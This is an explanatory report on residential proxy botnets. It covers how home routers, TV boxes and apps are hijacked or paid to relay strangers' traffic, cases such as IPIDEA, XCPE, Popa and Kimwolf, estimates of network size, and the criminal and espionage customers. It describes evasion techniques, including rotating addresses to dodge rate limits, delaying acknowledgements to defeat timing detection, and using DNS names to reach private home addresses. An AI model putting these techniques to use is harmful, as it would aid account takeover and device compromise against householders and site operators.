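# Residential proxy botnets: hijacked home connections as anonymous network access for criminals and AI agents

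## What is a residential proxy, and what does it hide?

A residential proxy relays a customer's internet traffic through somebody's home connection, so the traffic appears to come from that household's IP address. Companies sell access to millions of these connections. Some householders agreed to take part, often for a little money, but many others own a phone, television box or router that relays strangers' traffic without their knowledge. In *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a public warning from March 2026, the FBI calls residential proxies "a standard tool criminals use to look like ordinary users online", though many lawful businesses also rent them.

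A botnet is a set of devices that one party controls remotely without the owners' informed consent. Residential proxies and botnets overlap heavily, though a proxy can run entirely on volunteers' devices and some botnets never sell proxy access. Lumen, an American network operator whose research team tracks proxy botnets, counts nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 of them. The FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024) describes 911 S5, which had over 19 million compromised addresses in more than 190 countries, as both a residential proxy service and a botnet.

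### Why a home address is worth renting

An IP address is the number that computers on the internet use to find one another. IANA's *Number Resources* gives 192.0.2.53 as an example of IPv4, the older and still more common kind. IANA coordinates these numbers worldwide and gives large blocks of them to five regional registries. The registries pass smaller blocks to internet providers, which assign addresses to customers, according to the *Guide to Internet Number Resources* from ARIN, the North American registry. IPFYI's *How IP Addresses Are Assigned (IANA, RIRs, ISPs)* explains that a household typically gets a single address, which can change, while a company that rents out servers gets a large block. The home router shares the household's single address among all its devices, so a family's laptop and its compromised television box have the same address to the outside world.

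The registries publish who holds each block, so anyone can look up whether an address belongs to a broadband provider or a data centre. Only the provider knows which subscriber was using it. Website operators rely heavily on the difference between the two kinds of address. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining residential proxy* that sites routinely block data-centre ranges, which are easy to classify, but mostly let consumer ranges through. The reasoning is as much commercial as technical. Few shoppers browse from a rented server, so a shop can block data-centre traffic without losing many customers, which it could not do with a broadband provider's traffic.

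A home address starts with the benefit of the doubt, which is what the proxy customer is paying for, but it can still be blocked or rate-limited (capped in how many requests it may send). In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed explain that blocklists and rate limits rest on an old assumption that one address stands for one accountable party. That assumption is becoming less reliable because internet providers short of IPv4 addresses now put hundreds or even thousands of subscribers behind a single one, an arrangement called carrier-grade NAT. A site that blocks such an address shuts out everybody behind it. Giotsas and Fayed work at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, and they found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limit these shared addresses three times as often as others, even though the average share of automated traffic from them is lower (7% against 13.1%).

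### The path of one request

Suppose a customer in Europe wants to open an American shop's website as if from a house in Ohio. The customer's software sends the request, with a username and password, to the gateway, a server that belongs to the proxy company. The username can also specify the type of connection. Bright Data, one of the largest sellers, explains in its *Proxy products FAQ* that adding "-country-us" to the username selects an American connection. The gateway checks the credentials and passes the request to a suitable home device that is online, called the exit node. The exit node opens its own connection to the shop's server. The server receives only the household's address, so it sends its reply there, and the exit node passes the reply back through the gateway to the customer.

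Most commercial services work this way, according to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026). In China, many services connect the customer directly to the exit node, which makes the nodes easier for outsiders to list. The chain can also be longer. A botnet named Popa was behind NetNut, a large proxy seller, and Lumen saw traffic flow from NetNut's gateways to Popa's control servers, the machines that give enrolled devices their instructions. Of more than 1,000 servers that NetNut controlled, about 400 were gateways for customers and about 250 belonged to Popa. Sometimes the chain is shorter. When no home device can handle a request, Bright Data's gateway may send it directly from its own address, unless the customer has switched that off.

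Barnes and Tamayo, in *Residential Proxy Detection*, point out that the network connection to the destination begins at the exit node, but TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, runs unbroken from the customer to the destination. The exit node therefore forwards encrypted data that it cannot read. This determines most of what each party can and cannot learn.

| Party | Can observe and log | Normally cannot observe |
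|---|---|---|
| Customer's own internet provider | The connection to the gateway, its times and volume; also the site's name, if the customer's link to the gateway is unencrypted | The exit node; encrypted content |
| Proxy company, at the gateway | The customer's account and address, the site, the exit node, times and volume | Encrypted content |
| Householder, or the household's internet provider | The gateway's or control server's address; the sites contacted, times and volume | The customer's address; encrypted content |
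| Destination site | The household's address, and whatever the customer types or the customer's browser gives away | The customer's address; the gateway |

The customer and the destination appear together only at the gateway. The log that Bright Data shows its customers lists the time, source address, target and outcome of up to 200 recent requests, and the company's internal records may well hold more. The last column of the table also has an exception. A customer who installs a proxy company's certificate may enable that company to decrypt the traffic. Bright Data tells residential customers that they probably need to install its certificate, which it says secures the connection from end to end.

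A full log of a customer's activity is less useful if the seller doesn't know who the customer is, and sellers differ greatly in how much they ask customers about themselves. Bright Data restricts its residential product to companies that have passed a check by its compliance staff, according to its *Residential products FAQ*. Lumen quotes an advertisement from Doppelganger, a small service that ran on infected routers: "We do not require registration and do not monitor your actions."

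Barnes and Tamayo also signed up one home address with Honeygain and PacketStream, two services that pay people for spare bandwidth, and recorded about 69 hours of other people's traffic passing through it. They counted 38,803 connections to 42 countries. Roughly nine in ten were encrypted, but they could still see where the connections were going. The PacketStream traffic included 346 connections to mail servers and 222 lookups of Microsoft's login address, which suggested to them that somebody was harvesting or testing passwords. A householder with the same tools could have noticed this too, but could not have known whose passwords they were or who was trying them. The sample covers one address over a few days, so the mix of traffic may not be typical. Other households that relay traffic should still be able to see where it goes, because the system routes it through their connections.

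From the far end the picture is simpler. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, sent 58.5 million test requests through PacketStream and IPRoyal to web servers of their own. Those servers recorded 2.1 million different addresses, each of which an ordinary site would have taken for the visitor's own. (They had wanted to test Honeygain as well, but could not get past its background check.)

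A site operator can sometimes detect the relay from its timing. The first exchange of a connection travels only between the site and the exit node, while the first encrypted exchange travels to the customer and back, so it takes longer. Barnes and Tamayo measured this gap on servers in five regions and found it was about 4 milliseconds for direct visitors and between 246 and 265 milliseconds through IPRoyal's proxies. Chiapponi and colleagues had earlier proposed treating any gap over 50 milliseconds as a sign of a proxy. But when Barnes and Tamayo built a relay that deliberately delayed its first acknowledgement, the typical gap fell to 6 milliseconds, and 70.5% of connections passed under that threshold. Delaying the acknowledgement requires deep access to the home device, which an ordinary app may not have, though malware in a television box's firmware plausibly would. Even when detection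 works, the site operator learns only that someone is connecting through the household, and can't tell who it is.

### What the customer can choose

Besides the country, customers can usually pick a state, city, postcode or particular internet provider's network. The FBI gives the example of a fraudster with stolen bank credentials who rents an IP address in the victim's city so that the bank is less likely to flag the login.

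Customers also decide how long to keep an address. Oxylabs, another large seller, sends each request from a new address by default, according to its documentation, *Session Control & IP Rotation*. This suits someone collecting thousands of pages or guessing passwords, because no single address sends enough requests to reach a rate limit. Customers who need to stay logged in can keep the same address by using a fixed, or "sticky", session. It lasts ten minutes by default and up to 24 hours on request, but ends early if the customer sends nothing for a minute. The exit node belongs to a stranger who may switch it off during the session. The customer can choose whether the gateway then quietly moves the session to another home or the request fails.

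Services normally sell rotating access by the gigabyte, for under five dollars at the prices Rijo reports, and rent fixed addresses by the month. How a service charges is a clue to its supply. According to Lumen, botnets of fewer than 40,000 addresses, mostly infected routers, tend to let customers pick a specific address, and they compete on location. Large botnets compete on volume and sell cheap gigabytes.

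Sellers also offer ISP proxies, which are easy to confuse with residential ones. An ISP proxy's address is registered to a consumer internet provider, but it is used by a server in a data centre rather than a home device, so the connection doesn't drop when someone switches off a device at home. The supply is much smaller. Bright Data lists a shared pool of 10,000 ISP addresses, compared with more than 72 million residential ones. Residential address counts can overstate the number of devices, because a home device is counted many times if its provider keeps changing its address. When Google (2026) acted against NetNut in July, it put that network at no fewer than 2 million devices and said that the size of any of these networks is extremely hard to estimate.

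### How VPNs, Tor and data-centre proxies differ

All of these services replace the customer's address with another. A data-centre proxy uses the address of a rented server, which can be identified by looking up its address block. A commercial VPN encrypts all traffic between the customer's device and the VPN company's server, then forwards it from there, so many customers share a few addresses. Giotsas and Fayed easily collected these addresses, taking some from public directories and finding others by subscribing to several VPNs and recording the addresses their traffic came from.

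Tor, a free, volunteer-run network, sends traffic through a chain of relays, normally three, so that no single relay's operator knows both who is making a request and what they are requesting. But the last relays in the chain are publicly listed, and *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) puts their number at only 1,597, so a site operator can block them all with a short list.

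Sundvall and Brunsdon (2026), of the network security company Infoblox, point out that a website's operator knows when a Tor or VPN visitor is masked, but wrongly thinks they know who is connecting through a residential proxy. More precisely, the operator mistakes the visitor for something like "a broadband customer in Columbus", since an address doesn't come with a name attached. A residential proxy gives less protection against the intermediary than Tor does, because the gateway's operator can see both ends of the connection. Its advantage is with sites that turn masked visitors away.

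It is unclear how well residential proxies evade blocklists. Clark and colleagues cite earlier research in which known blocklists missed most residential proxy addresses. Barnes and Tamayo cite a 2020 comparison by Choi and colleagues in which 86% of about 6.4 million such addresses appeared on lists of suspected threats. The result apparently depends a lot on which lists are checked and when. A listing also goes out of date faster for a home than for a server, since the internet provider may give the address to a different household the following week.

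### Shared pools

Home devices join these networks through malware, code installed before sale, or a proxy SDK. A proxy SDK is ready-made code that a proxy company pays app developers to include, and it turns the user's device into an exit node. Users may formally consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) reports a survey in which 17.2% of American respondents said they were using an app that rewards them for sharing bandwidth, but only 8.8% could correctly identify how residential proxies work.

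A company that sells residential proxies may not run the network itself. Resellers sell access to another company's exit nodes under their own names, and Google is highly confident that many popular brands were reselling NetNut. Two customers who believe they are using competing services may therefore be sending traffic through the same home connection.

Customers of the same proxy network may use it for very different purposes. Corrons and Rubín list price monitoring, checking that advertisements appear where they should, and collecting data for AI among the lawful uses, and they name Deloitte and McDonald's as customers of Bright Data. Clark and colleagues report that Scattered Spider, a criminal hacking group, used proxies from Oxylabs and from Bright Data, which they call by its former name, Luminati. In one week of June 2026, Google observed 316 separate groups of hostile activity on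 NetNut's suspected exit nodes, some criminal and some engaged in espionage. A householder's device carries all of this traffic in the same way, and a site that blocks the device's address because of a password thief also blocks the price checker and the family.

The customer can also be an autonomous agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using online services without a person directing each step. An agent can easily send a request through a proxy. The example in Bright Data's documentation is one typed command that includes a username and password. Getting the account is harder, because it takes a means of payment and, at sellers that check their customers, a verified identity.

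## How do home devices end up in these networks?

A home device becomes an exit node when it runs a program that contacts the proxy network's servers and relays the traffic they send. The program has to start the connection from inside the home because a home router normally drops unsolicited connections from outside. It then either keeps the connection open or checks back periodically to receive customers' requests. A program that a factory secretly installs can work in much the same way as an app the householder chose.

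*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that proxy code turns up in off-brand electronics and streaming boxes, phone and smart TV apps, browser extensions, and pirated video games. Proxy companies continually need new homes because people unplug and replace their devices, and several companies pay outsiders to get their code onto more of them.

### Malware on computers and routers

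SocksEscort, a proxy service that police in several countries dismantled in March 2026, relied on malware called AVrecon. *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, by Santos of the security company Bitsight, puts the botnet at 369,000 routers and other connected devices and dates the sale of their traffic back to 2020. A router makes a good exit node because it stays on day and night, holds the household's public IP address and rarely runs security software.

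These break-ins can be almost entirely automatic. Trend Micro, another security company, tracked an operation it named Water Barghest, which had more than 20,000 devices by October 2024. Water Barghest's scripts looked up vulnerable devices in public databases such as Shodan, which catalogues equipment reachable from the internet, then broke in and installed malware named Ngioweb. Ngioweb ran in the device's memory, contacted its control servers and registered the device as a proxy. A device could be listed on a proxy marketplace as little as ten minutes after infection. Restarting a device should clear malware that exists only in memory, but unless the owner also fixes the flaw, the scripts can use it to break in again.

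More than one intruder can break into the same device. Telekom Security (2026) examined a customer's Zyxel device and found traces of two intrusions that were probably unrelated. One intruder had set up a simple relay, and the other used the device in a larger system for relaying traffic, scanning for further targets and passing on instructions.

Malware called Socks5Systemz has added Windows computers to proxy networks since at least 2016. It supplied a service named ProxyAM, now ProxyBox, and had infected more than 250,000 systems when Bitsight disrupted it in December 2023. Google found 3,075 Windows programs that contacted the servers of IPIDEA, a very large Chinese proxy company. Some posed as OneDrive or Windows Update. According to The Hacker News (2026), IPIDEA's operators did not distribute those programs directly, so other people must have spread them, presumably for money.

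### Proxy code in free apps

IPIDEA obtained many of its exit nodes by paying app developers, usually per download, to include its SDKs in their apps. The four SDKs, named Castar, Earn, Hex and Packet, together covered Android, Windows, iOS and webOS, which runs on LG televisions. The apps still did what they advertised.

IPIDEA's control servers formed two tiers. *Google Disrupts Major Residential Proxy Network IPIDEA* (Underhill, 2026) explains that an enrolled device first contacted a first-tier server by domain name and sent it diagnostic information. The server replied with the IP addresses of some second-tier servers. The device then periodically checked a second-tier server for customer traffic and forwarded any it found to its destination. Google counted about 7,400 second-tier servers, but SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy Network* reports that the number changed daily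 with demand.

With this arrangement, IPIDEA could add or replace relay servers without updating any apps, because each device requested the current addresses. All four SDKs sent devices to the same pool of second-tier servers, which showed Google's researchers that this was one centrally managed network, even though each SDK had its own first-tier domains and the company's 13 proxy and VPN brands looked like separate businesses.

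Google identified more than 600 Android apps containing code that contacted the first tier, including utilities, games and content apps from several download sources. IPIDEA also controlled free VPN apps, including Galleon VPN and Radish VPN, that worked as advertised but also enrolled the device in the network, letting strangers use its IP address. Many of the apps Google analysed did not disclose that they enrolled devices.

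Google found that IPIDEA's software relayed traffic through the device it ran on and also sent traffic to that device in attempts to compromise it.

### Code installed at the factory

A user can delete an app much more easily than they can change firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. A television box with proxy code in its firmware can begin relaying traffic soon after its owner first plugs it in.

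Researchers exposed the first big case, Badbox, in 2023. Somebody had added a backdoor to the firmware of cheap Android streaming boxes, tablets and phones during manufacture or distribution, and the security company HUMAN counted over 74,000 infected devices. *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (Abel, Agnese and colleagues) describes its successor, Badbox 2.0, as a major expansion that ran several kinds of fraud on the same backdoored devices. Qurium (2026), an organisation that hosts websites and investigates attacks on them, describes Badbox as a marketplace in which one party supplied the preinstalled launchers and command channels, affiliates brought schemes for making money, and proxy operators turned the boxes into exit nodes. Qurium says outsiders also got in through the same backdoors in late 2025.

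The XCPE botnet divided the work similarly, with the device manufacturer in the central role. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of Android devices, built and ran the backdoor for profit. The botnet had enrolled more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Videostrong had not answered questions from The Record or The Register when they published their reports.

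Some of the affected models had passed the compatibility and security tests required for Google's certification, so buyers who followed the usual advice to choose a certified box could still have bought an infected one. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that Videostrong disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only after the device's first boot, so the testers did not see it running. Google says it has since changed its review process.

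The main component, a package named x.cpe, ran with system-level privileges. It wiped the device's user-consent settings and switched off the app checks in Google Play Protect, Android's built-in defence against malware, so that it could install more software without asking the user. It then fetched its configuration from a web server and opened a lasting connection over MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. The operators could use that connection to install an app, run commands, capture the screen or inject keystrokes, and Google watched them take live screenshots and copy account information.

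If the owner uninstalled x.cpe, the next restart brought it back from the /oem/ partition, a separate part of the device's storage. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) cites researchers who say antivirus tools and factory resets may not remove it permanently either. The paper found no way for an ordinary user to confirm that a home IP address was being rented out. Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy providers, published 182 model names seen in the case but warned that the name alone does not prove that a box is infected. The backdoor also stays in the firmware after the takedown (Arntz, 2026, *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*).

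Videostrong made its money by loading other parties' modules onto the boxes. Most of these modules involved residential proxies and bandwidth sharing, while others generated fake advertising views or were further backdoors. Google found as many as three proxy SDKs on one device. The operators could redesign the malware on a box long after its sale. From late 2024 they split the work between x.cpe, which received the orders, and a separate loader, which ran the money-making modules. In August 2026 they began removing that loader in bulk and installing replacements disguised as system apps, some of which could copy themselves into the protected system partition.

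Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) identifies the companies behind several of the SDKs. One, AppSalt, is another name for Honeygain, the bandwidth-sharing service whose background check had stopped Huang and colleagues from signing up as customers. Honeygain belongs to Oxylabs, which relaunched as Source in October 2026, reportedly at a valuation of $3.6 billion, and did not respond to Krebs's request for comment. Google also named NetNut, EarnFM and Traffmonetizer, among others. Finding a company's SDK on an infected box doesn't prove that the company knew how it got there, since a company that pays for installations could be paying a botnet operator on the same terms as a games developer. But it does suggest that a company with strict checks on its customers can have weak checks on its suppliers.

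Most of the infected devices were television boxes, but Google also found the backdoor in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs. Synthient traced it to boxes sold under the MECOOL brand, which belongs to Skyworth, a publicly traded Chinese company. MECOOL boxes had become popular after Linus Tech Tips, a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers, endorsed one in 2023.

Popa, the botnet behind NetNut, has a narrower design. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) describes software that does little except proxy traffic. It registers the device, keeps a long-lived encrypted connection and opens a tunnel whenever a customer needs one. Experts consider it a plugin for Vo1d, a larger botnet of unofficial Android television boxes. Qurium also found one of Popa's control domains in dozens of pirated or modified streaming apps, so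 a household could get Popa with a television box or by installing one of these apps.

### How Kimwolf used proxies to infect more devices

In late 2025 a botnet called Kimwolf spread to millions of Android television boxes through residential proxy networks. Proxy customers normally request public websites, but an exit node can also connect to other devices in the same home. If the proxy company allows requests to those devices, a customer can get past the router and reach equipment that should be inaccessible to outsiders.

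Most proxy companies knew about this and took basic precautions. Home networks use address ranges reserved for private use, such as those beginning with 192.168, and proxy companies usually refuse requests for them. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that Kimwolf's operators evaded this rule by changing their settings in DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses, so that a domain name pointed to a private address. A request for that name contained no forbidden address, so it passed the check. The name then translated to the address of a device inside the house, and the exit node connected to it.

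Android Debug Bridge (ADB) is an Android service that lets developers install software and run commands from another machine. At least 67% of the devices in the botnet had ADB switched on by default with no authentication required, according to a separate article by The Hacker News (2026), so the attackers could connect and install their malware. The infected device may often have been the exit node itself, because researchers suspect that many of the boxes came with proxy SDKs already installed.

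Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* traced the infections to this weakness. On 17 December 2025, Synthient alerted 11 leading proxy providers, all of which were affected to some degree. According to SecurityWeek, the company believes IPIDEA was the main target because it allowed access to every port, and so to every network service on a device. On 27 December, IPIDEA blocked access to local devices and a range of sensitive ports. Dozens of providers eventually made similar fixes, which helped break Kimwolf into smaller pieces.

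Kimwolf is best known for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, but *Kimwolf Exposed*, from XLab at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, found that the operators mainly used the botnet for proxying. The operators also sell residential proxy access, so existing exit nodes were helping to recruit new ones.

An infected box looks up its control server through encrypted DNS, which makes the lookup harder to spot, and accepts commands only after verifying the server's digital signature. Someone who takes over one of the botnet's domains can therefore count the devices that connect but can't control them. After several takedowns in December 2025, the operators began storing a disguised form of the control server's address in an Ethereum blockchain record, which domain registrars can't delete.

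The same weakness affects workplaces. Infoblox reported that nearly a quarter of its cloud security customers had queried Kimwolf's domains, which suggests that their networks contained exit nodes. These queries indicate that someone could probe the networks from within, though they don't show that an infection followed.

### Paid bandwidth sharing

Other exit nodes belong to people who deliberately installed the software in return for a small payment. IPIDEA also offered such apps, advertising "easy cash" for unused bandwidth. In its July 2026 account of the NetNut operation, Google called payment for bandwidth a primary way malicious proxy networks grow and advised consumers to be extremely wary of it.

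These apps work much like an SDK hidden in a game, except that the user has agreed to something. Corrons and Rubín describe how harmless the offer sounds, since a home connection is idle most of the time. The offer leaves out the kind of traffic that Barnes and Tamayo recorded, some of which looked like password testing.

One person's agreement also affects everybody else on the network. Santos warns employers about staff who install such apps on work devices. A home computer that relays strangers' traffic while connected to a company's VPN could give an attacker a direct path into the company. In November 2026 Krebs on Security reported that several White House staff members had residential proxy software on their computers or mobile devices that made their IP addresses available to rent. It is hard for outsiders to establish how many exit nodes belong to informed volunteers, because a volunteer's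 connection and a hijacked one both look like a household to the destination site.

### ISP proxies

ISP proxies run on servers in data centres and need no home device. The seller rents the addresses in bulk from a consumer internet provider. Santos considers this one of the more legitimate ways to obtain residential addresses, because the seller has a contract with the provider and doesn't use householders' equipment.

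It also means that better home security cannot reduce this part of the supply, which is limited by the number of IPv4 addresses that providers are willing to rent out. The addresses also tend to be fixed and consecutive, which should make it easier for a site to block many at once after catching a few.

### How many devices are there?

Researchers usually measure a proxy network by sending requests through it to their own servers, as Huang and colleagues did. Mi and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Resident Evil* to collect about six million addresses from five services. Their study is still a common starting point, though the market has changed a great deal since.

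Santos did the same on a larger scale between 19 January and 15 March 2026. Bitsight chose 30 services known for weak customer checks from a list of more than 150, and recorded 53.3 million distinct IPv4 addresses, including 8.4 million on the busiest day. Other researchers' counts differ in what they measure and how.

| Network or area | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 services with weak customer checks | 53.3 million in 55 days | Addresses recorded by Santos |
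| NetNut | At least 2 million | Devices, as estimated by Google |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million | Devices enrolled by the backdoor itself, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Kimwolf | 2.7 million in three days | Addresses that contacted a domain XLab had taken over |
| United States | 20 million | Connections used by proxy services, according to the Digital Citizens Alliance |

*Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the American figure in June, citing a campaign group. The figure is hard to reconcile with Lumen's count of nearly 20 million addresses a day for proxy botnets worldwide, unless the group counted connections over a longer period or included networks that Lumen does not. It is safer to treat it as evidence that the American total is many millions than as a count of households.

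Most of the uncertainty comes from counting IP addresses instead of devices. Changing addresses inflate the count, while carrier-grade NAT can put several devices behind one address, which lowers it. Devices also go offline at night or during holidays. This is why a total over 55 days can be more than six times the total for the busiest day.

XLab controlled one of the Kimwolf botnet's domains, so it could count only the devices that contacted that domain. On 4 December 2025, other parties took down some of the botnet's other control servers, and many of the devices that lost contact tried XLab's domain instead. XLab counted 1.83 million addresses that day and estimated from this that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. After the operators changed the malware's settings, fewer devices contacted XLab's domain and the daily count fell to about 200,000, though most of the devices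 were probably still infected.

Proxy companies also resell access, which Google described in the IPIDEA case too, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. A box with three SDKs may appear in three companies' pools, and in more if those companies have resellers. Santos put the daily peaks of two IPIDEA brands, LunaProxy and 922Proxy, at 1.85 million and 1.64 million exit nodes, or nearly 3.5 million combined, but put the daily peak for the whole IPIDEA group at only 2.8 million. The two brands may have peaked on different days, but it seems likely that they were selling access through many of the same homes.

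Sellers have an incentive to quote the largest pool size they can. Many advertise pools of more than 50 million, but Santos found between 10,000 and 2.5 million nodes available at one time, depending on the service. IPIDEA advertised over 6.1 million addresses updated daily, more than twice Santos's peak. The lower numbers matter more to customers, who can only use exit nodes that are currently online.

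Google estimates that the XCPE takedown would also cut off at least 10 million other devices infected with malware that Videostrong's affiliates spread by other routes. Many of those devices never had x.cpe on them, so adding them to the 1.3 million would not give the size of the XCPE botnet. However, Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, calls the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative".

### How many exit nodes are infected?

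To find out how many of the 53.3 million addresses belonged to hijacked devices, Santos compared them with Bitsight's sinkhole records. A sinkhole is a server that researchers put in place of a botnet's control server, so that infected devices contact it instead. About 15% of the addresses had contacted a sinkhole for malware within the same 24 hours, and about 13% showed signs of "riskware", a looser category. The two groups overlap considerably, so the percentages can't be added. Santos gives a headline figure of about 20% of exit nodes communicating with the sinkholes.

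He calls this a strict lower bound, and the real share for hijacked devices in general is probably higher. Bitsight's sinkholes cover only some malware families, and they miss dormant devices and those whose original control server still works. Software such as XCPE and Popa can also turn a box into an exit node without contacting a sinkhole.

Other features of the method could overstate how many exit nodes are infected. Santos matched IP addresses, and one address may cover a whole household or, behind carrier-grade NAT, hundreds of households. The exit node could therefore be a volunteer's laptop, while the infected machine is a television box elsewhere in the home or in another home. Santos also notes that the malware he detected may not be the program running the proxy. The riskware figure is even weaker evidence, because its two largest categories were abandoned calendar software and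 ColorOS, the version of Android on Oppo phones, and neither shows that a device has been hijacked. Bitsight also deliberately chose services with weak customer checks, so its 20% figure may not apply to more careful sellers.

For IPIDEA's group, Santos goes further and estimates that the true share approaches 50%. His main evidence is that Bitsight's sinkholes recorded over 3 million infections a day from malware linked to the group, which had 2.8 million active exit nodes at its peak. The botnets were therefore large enough to supply half the nodes, but this doesn't prove that they did. More direct evidence comes from 25 January 2026, which Santos says was the day before Google's action. Bitsight saw 302,238 addresses with Vo1d infections serving as IPIDEA exit nodes, 55% of all the Vo1d infections it could see that day. This suggests that the group was using more than half of a major botnet,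 though those addresses equalled only about a tenth of the group's peak number of exit nodes.

### What providers say about consent

Proxy companies generally say that the people whose devices serve as exit nodes have agreed to take part. Alarum, NetNut's parent company, said that NetNut places "significant emphasis on appropriate notice and consent mechanisms" and checks its customers. Alarum also rejected the word "botnet" for Popa, saying that the SDKs only share bandwidth and do not compromise the devices they run on.

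Moishi Kramer, a NetNut vice president whose earlier company, Ninjatech, created the Popa SDK, told Krebs on Security that the code was designed to run only after the app containing it had obtained the user's consent. He said Ninjatech had sold the code to third parties, including resellers, about five years earlier, and that a developer cannot control what buyers do with software. He also said that neither he nor NetNut operated the infrastructure that researchers were calling Popa.

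The evidence is hard to reconcile with the last part. Synthient analysed the SDK and observed traffic from NetNut's customers leaving through devices that ran it, and Lumen saw NetNut's gateways sending traffic to Popa's control servers. Qurium found that ninjatech.io was one of the domains controlling the botnet, although Kramer denies controlling that domain. NetNut was selling access to the boxes, whoever installed Popa on them. The FBI held the company responsible for operating Popa and, with help from industry partners, seized hundreds of its domains in July 2026.

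Kramer's general point about distribution is more plausible, and it explains why assurances about consent are so unreliable. The proxy company relies on the app to get the user's consent, and often pays for each installation. It may never see the screen where the user supposedly agreed, and if the app is a backdoor in a television box, there may have been no such screen. Google found that the owners of XCPE boxes neither knew nor consented, regardless of what the terms of the SDKs on them required.

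Responding to the accusations, an IPIDEA spokesperson acknowledged to The Wall Street Journal that the company had pursued "relatively aggressive market expansion strategies" and had advertised in places such as hacker forums, but said it had always opposed illegal conduct. Grass, another bandwidth-sharing service, turned up on the popular Superbox streaming device. Grass's founder denied any affiliation with the device's maker. Brundage says Videostrong's malware also distributed Grass's software.

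Google says providers' claims of ethical sourcing are "often incorrect or overstated". Google makes Android and has an interest in blaming others for what goes wrong on it, but independent findings from Synthient, Qurium and Bitsight support its judgement. Some householders did agree to share their connections, and a company could in principle prove this by keeping a record of each consent and letting outsiders audit its suppliers. If it offers only a general statement that its network is consensual, customers have little means of telling paid volunteers from people whose devices were enrolled without their consent.

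## Who rents home connections, and do AI agents need them?

Fraudsters, government hackers, market researchers and AI companies rent home connections, sometimes from the same seller in the same week. They want to reach websites that would block them or show them different content if they connected from their own addresses. An AI agent opening accounts without a person or organization backing it could have the same problem, though there is little evidence about such agents.

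### Criminals

Much of the criminal use consists of attempts to log in to other people's accounts. In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from one site and tries them on others, because people often reuse them. In password spraying, the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Both take thousands of attempts, so rotating addresses appeal to attackers. The FBI's *Proxies and Configurations Used for Credential Stuffing Attacks on Online Customer Accounts* (2022) warned American companies that criminals were using proxies to mask and automate these attacks.

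Some customers send many login attempts through a single address. Huang and colleagues, whose tests of two proxy services were described earlier, also ran their own exit nodes and recorded the traffic. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* describes one node that relayed 78,405 connections to AT&T's login system on 6 November 2022, almost one a second. The researchers also captured 549,000 distinct spam messages addressed to 2.29 million recipients.

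Advertising fraud is another large use. Publishers earn money when people see advertisements, so a dishonest publisher can send fake visitors through home connections to make them look like real viewers. Help Net Security also lists ticket scalping, phishing and hiding the servers that control malware, and reports that addresses in the United States, Canada and Europe are in particular demand.

Some customers want to infect devices in the home, as Kimwolf's operators did. Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* names three newer botnets that spread in the same way: Potassium, Katana and Drifter. Port 5555, the default for Android Debug Bridge, was the third most common destination port for traffic leaving the Popa botnet, after the two ports for ordinary web traffic. Attempts to reach devices through port 5555 have slowly declined. Synthient attributes this to overcrowding,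 as rival attackers remove each other's malware, close the security hole after getting in or accidentally break the devices, leaving fewer vulnerable ones.

### Government hackers

In one week of January 2026, Google observed more than 550 threat groups using addresses it had identified as IPIDEA exit nodes. According to Help Net Security, they included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, which among other things sprayed passwords and accessed victims' cloud software and internal systems. In one week of June, Google saw 316 groups on NetNut, which they also used to hide their location when connecting to their own servers.

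The two figures describe different networks, so they don't show a fall in use. They are also only rough counts of organisations. The June figure counts what Google calls "threat clusters", which are sets of activity that analysts have grouped together, and analysts sometimes discover later that two clusters are the work of the same people. But even half of either number would be a lot of hostile customers for one network in one week.

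A state-linked group can also mix rented addresses with devices it has hijacked itself. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and CNMF, a US military cyber unit, attributes QTFY to a company in Nanjing that does business with units of China's Ministry of State Security. The group's network, QTRouter, combines addresses from commercial proxy services, servers at Alibaba Cloud and compromised internet-connected devices, and its users can chain several of these together. The commercial proxies help hide the group's traffic among other customers' harmless traffic. The agencies found signs that, besides QTFY's staff, Chinese government personnel in four places had used QTRouter.

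Location matters for some of these targets, and a rule that admits only domestic visitors is of little use when anyone can rent a domestic address. Huang and colleagues found suspicious connections to 73 sensitive systems in China, including airport and water supply controls, and remote desktops inside government agencies. All of that traffic came through exit nodes in China. The researchers also saw visits to seven American military websites that restrict access by location, and only their American nodes relayed those visits.

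The records include 20,713 connections to government, military and educational websites, about one in 5,600 of the total. These visits were not necessarily espionage. The government site that appeared most often was Hungary's consular service, where somebody may have been looking for appointments.

### Companies collecting web data

Most lawful customers scrape the web, which means they automatically copy large numbers of pages. A retailer may want to know what its competitors charge in twenty countries, and a marketing firm may want to see how its clients rank in local search results. Help Net Security also lists app testing, fraud verification and security research as uses.

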